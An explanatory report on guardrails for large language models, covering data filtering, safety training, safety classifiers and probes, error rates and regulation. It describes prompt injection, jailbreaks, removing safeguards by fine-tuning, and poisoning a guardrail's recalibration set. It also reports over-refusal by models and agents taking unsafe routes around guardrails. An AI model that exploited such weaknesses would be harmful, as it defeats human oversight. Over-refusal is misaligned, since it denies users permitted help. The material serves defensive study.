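# Guardrails for large language models: how they enforce fairness, security and harm prevention, how mature they are, and what regulators can require

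## What guardrails are and how to judge whether they are mature

A guardrail for a large language model is any technical measure, in the model or around it, used to keep the model's outputs or actions within a stated policy. An airline might forbid its website chatbot to insult customers, show one passenger another's booking, or refund a non-refundable ticket. A few lines of code can reliably block the refund, but nobody has written down exactly what counts as an insult. Whether guardrails are mature enough to rely on therefore depends on the kind of guardrail and the harm.

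### How a language model works and where a guardrail can act

A language model continues text by computing, from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) points out that the same question can therefore draw different answers on different occasions, and that it is hard to predict or prove what a model will produce at a given moment. An engineer also cannot stop a model from producing insults by deleting a line of code, because no single line produces them.

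The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples (pre-training), then refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer (post-training). Finally, they build it into a system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

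An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. The model writes a proposed action, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then proposes the next action. Because web pages and emails enter the same text as the user's request, an attacker can plant instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection.

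Guardrails can act all along this path, starting with the training data. Developers can remove material that would teach dangerous skills, such as some virology papers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and it can prevent later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in protein models with downloadable weights, but that its effects might not survive further training.

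In safety training, developers teach the model to decline risky requests or answer them safely. One form is adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. Because developers need specific examples of failure to train against, they lag behind attackers who find new methods.

Once the model is in service, guardrails can act on each exchange. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its policy forbids, by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. A check on the incoming request can block it before the model uses computation to answer. A check during processing reads the model's internal state, which requires access that an outside customer usually lacks. A check on the reply can catch harm that was not apparent in the request. Safety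 classifiers, which label requests or replies as allowed or forbidden, perform many of these checks.

When a model acts as an agent, guardrails can check its actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that sits between the agent and its tools. The guard receives each proposed action along with the user's task, the application, the record of earlier steps and a stored item about the user. It returns one of three decisions: execute, ask the user, or refuse. Other guardrails between the agent and its tools change what passes through. In an example from *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent has permission to read a customer database, and a guardrail masks the customers' personal details before the text reaches the model.

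Where a guardrail is placed also determines who can remove it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can run the model without the surrounding filters. Only the guardrails built in through the training data and training remain, and a determined user can undo much of their effect by training the model further.

### How the term came into use

For years, "guardrail" has had both a broad political sense and a narrow technical one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) used the broad sense when it warned of significant risks "without appropriate guardrails" and discussed companies' safety policies. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used the narrower engineering sense, defining a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether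 and how to take enforcement action to reduce the risk. This definition covers filters but not safety training.

Dong and colleagues looked at three open-source tools. Meta's Llama Guard is a model that sorts requests and replies into categories the user specifies. Nvidia's NeMo compares a request with stored examples and steers the conversation along programmed paths. Guardrails AI checks the reply against a specification and prompts the model again if a check fails. In their view, these tools supplied basic infrastructure, but nobody had thoroughly studied whether it could be used to build a satisfactory guardrail. They urged developers to adopt the engineering process used for safety-critical software, citing standards from the car and aircraft industries.

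A longer survey from the same year, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), still called "guardrails" a colloquial name. Of the six toolkits it compared, all addressed toxic language and invented facts, three addressed fairness, one addressed privacy, and none addressed robustness. The technical sense has since widened. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* counts "mechanisms, policies, or constraints" as guardrails, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) deals with legal powers, incident reporting and liability. Laws and company policies can require guardrails but do not themselves stop a reply or an action, so it helps to distinguish them from guardrails.

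### Fairness, security and harm prevention

Fairness guardrails protect people from unequal treatment. For example, if an employer asks a model to rank job applications, and two are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, the model should rank them alike. Ayyamperumal and Ge describe a test for this, called counterfactual evaluation, which changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the output changes. A filter that looks at one reply at a time will usually miss this kind of unfairness, because it appears only when the rankings are compared, and neither ranking need contain an offensive word.

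Security guardrails protect users and operators from attackers. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise her email when one message contains hidden instructions to forward her invoices to a stranger. Her own request is harmless, but the guardrail has to protect her from whoever wrote those instructions.

Harm prevention covers damage to users and third parties from what the model says or does. For example, a man might ask a chatbot how to read his former partner's messages without her noticing. In this case the user is the source of the danger, and the person at risk is not in the conversation. Harm prevention can overlap with security, as when someone uses a jailbreak (an attack on the system) to get instructions for hurting others.

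### What the error rates mean

Take 100 requests, of which the policy forbids 20 and allows 80, and a guardrail that sorts them as follows.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Allowed requests | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of forbidden cases that the guardrail catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed cases that it wrongly flags or blocks, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Over-refusal happens when any part of the system declines a request that the policy allows. If the model itself declines another 4 of the 76 allowed requests that reach it, the system wrongly refuses 8 of 80, or 10%.

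In most services, forbidden requests are far rarer than one in five, so a guardrail with a 5% false positive rate can block more allowed requests than forbidden ones. If the policy forbids one request in 1,000, then 100,000 requests include 100 forbidden ones, of which this guardrail blocks 90. It also blocks 4,995 of the 99,900 allowed requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are allowed by the policy.

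Designers can usually trade missed harmful content for wrongly blocked harmless content, or the reverse, by changing the score at which a classifier blocks. Safety training involves a similar trade. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor in coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also over-refused more often. Over-refusal can be frequent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, and flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology.

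A guardrail's false positive rate also depends on what the developer counts as an error. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign uses. It counts only "uses the classifier is not intended to block" as false positives. Blocking a harmless request inside the margin therefore doesn't raise the false positive rate, though the user still gets no answer. Wang and colleagues would also consider the delay a guardrail adds and the computing power it uses, since one that doubles the waiting time may be switched off.

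The detection rate, too, needs a second look once somebody is trying to defeat the guardrail. In ordinary use, forbidden requests arrive in whatever words people happen to choose, and the rate is an average over that mix. An adaptive attacker studies one particular guardrail and changes method until something gets through. For that person a single wording that works is enough. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

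sup_P Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True]

where P is any possible prompt, R is the model's reply to it, and JUDGE is a test of whether R meets the harmful objective G. The term "sup" stands for the highest probability that any prompt can approach or reach, so the average over prompts drops out altogether. With a guardrail in place, the attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the reply is still harmful.

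Repeated attempts can defeat a guardrail that blocks most attacks. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing the guardrail in the table, an attacker would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts are not independent. Resending the same words to a fixed filter achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula suggests. Attacks are also plentiful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful ones against leading models. Good results in ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will stop a determined attacker. However, a guardrail that experts can break may still prevent many accidents and casual misuses.

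### Five questions about maturity

Error rates are only part of what a buyer or a regulator needs to know. Five questions give a fuller yardstick:

1. Is the policy precise?
2. Can outsiders measure the guardrail's performance?
3. Does anyone know the failure rate in real use?
4. Does performance survive a new model or a new attack?
5. Is someone answerable for failure?

Official guidance from the AI Security Institute covers some of the same points. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, document evidence with the help of third parties, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all of this is sufficient. The advice concerns misuse, leaves the final judgement to the developer, and does not include redress for people harmed by a failure.

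Precision matters because code can enforce a precise rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests guardrails on 50 airline tasks in which some customers try to break the rules, for example by asking for a refund on a non-refundable flight. The guardrails reject every tool call that breaks a rule they encode, so violations of those rules cannot occur. Most policies are harder to state precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats. The same answer can serve education and defence or inform an attacker, and the question does not show which use the user intends. Developers also cannot rely on a model to turn their intentions into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8%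 to 34.2% of such translations kept the intended meaning.

Outsiders struggle to measure what a guardrail contributes because the model also refuses requests, and published figures usually combine the two kinds of refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counted them separately. The guardrail produced none of the refusals when the attack came through a channel it did not read, and 41 to 45% when it read what the attacker had sent. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluator gave it the plain request behind the attack, which the defence as built would never see in deployment. A buyer who knows only the combined figure may be paying for refusals that the model would have made anyway. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that outsiders there have no statutory right of access to models, and that nobody routinely and independently verifies companies' safety claims.

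Data on failure rates in real use are even scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. For agents, Dantas and colleagues judged runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, to be the most mature way of enforcing rules, but they gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. A guardrail can also score well on a test without producing a useful result. In one study they reviewed, a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This was a single study in a narrow domain, and the figure may well change. Better figures would require someone to record failures in real use, but the Business, Innovation, Science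 and Trade Committee notes that Britain has no mandatory incident reporting.

A guardrail can fail even when nobody changes it, which makes durability easy to overlook. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset. In ten of the 18 measurements the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell to half or less. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A standard quality score, which measures how well the classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, barely changed, so a check based on it did not reveal the problem. An easy fix is to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, which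 brought the rate back to target in all nine measurements of the first phase. But this also gives attackers a new way to disable the guardrail. When the researchers contaminated 1% of the stored set with harmful prompts, the reset classifier caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Such a case also shows why it is hard to assign responsibility. The provider, who develops the model and puts it on the market, may update it on its own schedule. The deployer, who uses the model in a service or workplace, may have bought the guardrail from a third company and may still believe that it blocks one harmless request in a hundred. If the guardrail now blocks fifteen, or lets through an attack it used to catch, each of the three can blame another. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among the gaps in British law.

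## Training the model itself to decline or answer safely

Safety training adjusts the model's weights. It leaves no written rule that an engineer could look up or correct, so developers have to test the model to find out what the training achieved.

### From a written policy to trained behaviour

Safety training starts with a written policy. OpenAI sorts its safety-related training prompts into categories such as privacy and illicit wrongdoing, each with a specification that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rewrote its specification on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, advice on breaking the law. The new version bases the decision on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user who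 asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, but no usable instructions. A user who announces an intention to hurt someone gets a polite refusal, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

Developers then need example conversations, each pairing a prompt with the kind of reply the policy calls for. Standard safety training has relied heavily on people to label such examples, though models can now generate them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to make the example replies more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example reply, training reduces

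−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. After training on many examples in which a request for break-in instructions is followed by a refusal, the model becomes likely to refuse similar requests.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The grader is usually another model, which has learned from human raters' preferences or applies written rules. The model being trained also learns the grader's mistakes, so a grader that rewards every refusal on a sensitive subject will produce a model that refuses too much.

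### Reasoning over the policy

In the usual version of this sequence, developers use the policy to label examples, but the model never sees the policy itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason why trained models still comply with malicious prompts and refuse harmless ones. The model has to infer the rules from examples, which leads to poorly drawn boundaries. It also has to answer without first reasoning through borderline cases.

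OpenAI's alternative starts with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. At this point, the company has trained the model only to be helpful. Developers put the relevant policy at the start of each training prompt and record the model's reasoning and reply. A second model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. The grader used in the reinforcement learning stage also has access to the policy.

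OpenAI tested o1, a model trained in this way, against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on malicious jailbreak prompts and on harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. It found that o1 was better both at refusing the malicious prompts and at answering the harmless requests. In one published example, o1 deciphers a disguised request for a payment method the police could not trace, recognises the trick and refuses. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety training, because o1 also differed from the other models in other ways.

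The approach also depends on how well a model can reason. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues point out that open-source models typically lack advanced reasoning and that researchers had barely studied whether the approach works in them. Some failures may also originate before safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model that developers start with.

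### Giving the safest useful answer

A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess what the user intends. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two versions of a request for the electrical figures needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering calculation and refused when the wording was blunter, although answering either prompt would have given out the same dangerous information.

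Their alternative, safe completion, judges the reply instead of the user. During fine-tuning the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply earns the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. Minor violations of the policy lower s and severe ones reduce it to zero. Suppose a detailed, dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. It earns nothing. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, while a safe overview that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. If the developer added the two scores instead, the dangerous answer would still collect 0.9 for being useful. The helpfulness score also gives credit for good alternatives, so the model has something to gain even when it must decline. Asked the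 pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used a reasoning model to grade the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe on the others, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Among finished products, GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

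The remaining unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The gains in helpfulness call for more caution. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version gained more than one point on a four-point scale, but part of that gain reflects only the new style of refusing, because the scale by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provide better evidence. They compared the two matched versions on 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%.

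Safe completion has since become OpenAI's standard measure of model safety. Other researchers are looking for ways to improve refusals while the model is running. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between refusing and answering unchanged but steers the reply towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Harmful answers and over-refusal

A model that refuses more requests also gives fewer harmful answers, so its rate of harmful answers and its rate of refusing harmless requests mean little separately. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that, of two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of forbidden requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had reached 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Opus 4.5 also refused more harmless requests, 0.23%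 compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

If the tests are comparable, Opus 4.5 gave about 100 fewer harmful answers than Opus 4.1 for every 10,000 harmful requests, and refused ten more requests for every 10,000 harmless ones. Most people would accept that exchange, but the needless refusals clustered around chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a security engineer or a charity that helps trafficked people would run into them far more often than average.

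The 2026 system cards show that the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can shift in either direction with a new model, so a deployer who switches models can't assume that it stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved against malicious coding requests but also over-refused more. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model, although its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when users asked how to do something risky more safely. Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

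OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental caveats to its answers. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and ran them without the safeguards that surround the model in service. The scores are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a model is too permissive or too cautious in ordinary use.

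The same model can also apply different limits to different users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Other users then get fewer needless refusals, but how well this works depends largely on whether OpenAI has flagged the right people.

### Why training carries over imperfectly

Developers can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the requests it will receive. The model learns whatever best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and in most examples harmful content and harmful-sounding language occur together. A model that has learned to react to the language will do well on similar examples, but it will also answer a dangerous question in neutral wording, as o3 did, and refuse a novelist's harmless question because it mentions poison.

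Safety training also tends to leave the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities. A model trained to withhold information about dangerous chemistry still contains that information, and an unfamiliar kind of request may not trigger a refusal.

Training on a wider variety of attacks helps, and developers can measure how far the benefit extends by testing the model on attacks left out of training. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an automated attacker it had not used to produce training data. It also tested the model against unfamiliar attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models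 on both tests, which is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on. A person may still come up with an attack unlike those of the company's automated attackers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests in cybersecurity, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. The size of the improvement also depends on where the prompts came from. In its system card, OpenAI warns that it designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models would be expected to score low. OpenAI treats training as one layer and surrounds the model with classifiers and other checks.

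### Models that anyone can download

A downloaded model runs without those outer layers, so more depends on its training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, further fine-tuning could consistently defeat existing techniques for making safeguards tamper-resistant within several hundred steps (updates of the weights) or fewer. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents can also weaken the safeguards without noticing, because even training on harmless text can have this effect.

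A provider can do little about a weakness in a model once it has released the weights for download. It can publish a better version, but the old copies still work on other people's computers. By contrast, if OpenAI discovers a serious weakness in a model it hosts, it can retrain or withdraw the model for all users.

Because safeguards added after training are so easy to remove, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version. Their filter first searched for documents with two or more terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier could then review the documents that the search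 caught and return the harmless ones to the training data. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

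The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

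The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterward. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

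Ten thousand steps is still not very many, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, and note that the biology dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Training the models on false biology to strengthen the protection brought no convincing benefit.

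Filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous information well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and supplied text. Supplied text may add little danger where the user could have read it without the model's help.

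Two other teams filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text instead of scientific knowledge, and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive. If they are right, filtering could help keep a model from explaining how to modify a virus, but would do little to stop it from insulting an airline's customers.

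The experiments used small models without chat training, and stronger attacks might recover more. The AI Security Institute's doubts about filtered protein models also give reason not to assume that the resistance will appear everywhere. It is also hard to know how much commercial models benefit. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

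## Classifiers that screen requests and replies

When a provider finds a gap in a model's safety training, it has to retrain the model to close it. A safety classifier is separate from the model it guards and easier to change. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) gives this as the practical argument for external guardrails.

### From a written policy to a decision

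Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built the first version, starting with a written policy, the "constitution", that lists allowed and forbidden content in plain language. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

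A language model then writes the training examples. Anthropic uses a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and prompts it to write requests in every category of the constitution, along with replies. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new ones. The developers also add many harmless requests so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like.

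With these examples, the developers fine-tune one language model to judge requests and another to judge replies. After every token, the reply classifier scores the text so far to estimate whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system can therefore stop a reply before it is finished, though the user may already have read part of it.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a decision. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the guarded system's refusal rate on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's.

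Finally, the provider decides what happens to exchanges that score above the threshold. The system can block the exchange, send the request to a weaker model, or let the exchange through and log it for later review. Logging can reveal attacks that are spread across many requests and that no single exchange would show, which is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days.

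### Word lists, language models and probes

The simplest classifier is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little computing power, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But a list that contains "mustard gas" will block a pupil's question about the use of mustard gas in the First World War and miss dangerous requests that avoid the term. Word lists work better as a first pass, as in the training-data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built.

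A small language model trained to screen requests and replies, such as Llama Guard, can consider context. Such models usually assign a label in a single step, which is fast but, according to Sai and colleagues, often brittle when a case is ambiguous or someone tries to deceive the model. Newer guard models write out their reasoning first, which makes them more accurate but slower. Sai and colleagues trained a model to reason in its internal state without writing the reasoning out. It matched the accuracy of a comparable reasoning guard and ran 12.9 times faster.

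An operator can also put the policy in a general-purpose language model's prompt and ask the model for a verdict. The operator can then change the policy just by editing the prompt. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service. Anthropic tried prompted classifiers early on, but Sharma and colleagues preferred trained classifiers because these use less computing power and let developers correct weaknesses systematically.

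A linear probe is far cheaper than any of these models because it reuses work the main model has already done. As a language model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = sigmoid(W · activations + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

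W holds the weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 4 gives 98%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

One odd token can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The token that scores 8 would, on its own, give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%. In deployment, a running average smooths the scores in a similar way and uses less memory.

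Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises another difficulty. The label covers the whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges open harmlessly. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give token t the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged total at that token and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can call an innocent opening innocent without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, and training pushes it down.

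Each probe depends on the model whose activations it reads, so the model updates that Shire and Kim tested could disrupt its false positive rate. Probes can also fail on kinds of text that were not in their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging can hide a brief harmful passage. Their redesigned probes use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding a classification question to the end of the input also helped probes recognise malicious requests from test sets they had not been trained on.

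### The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic first tested a deliberately strict prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

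The test also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to this error.

To make a more usable version, the team expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

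Human testers had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the later version, which had the low refusal rate, had faced only automated tests. A public demonstration in February 2025 helped to fill that gap. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a live service.

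### The 2026 version

The 2025 system judged requests and replies separately, so it could miss replies that were dangerous only in context. For example, "Heat it gently for two hours" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "it" refers to, which a classifier can't determine from the reply alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, using the request as context. The exchange classifier was more robust but needed about 50% more computing power than the two it replaced.

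Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reduces computation by arranging classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Users don't notice the handoff, so the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying them.

In the final version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the first screening. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

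z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic says the extra computation is roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

Testers attacked four successive designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

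| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

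The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final rate is based on a single discovery in 1,736 hours of testing. If the final version were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, and discoveries were independent, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability. Even at the rate of the rebuilt 2025 design, the chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs.

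The test results for the two-stage cascade are another reason for caution. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one in the final version when the paper appeared, but that version had faced the fewest queries of the four.

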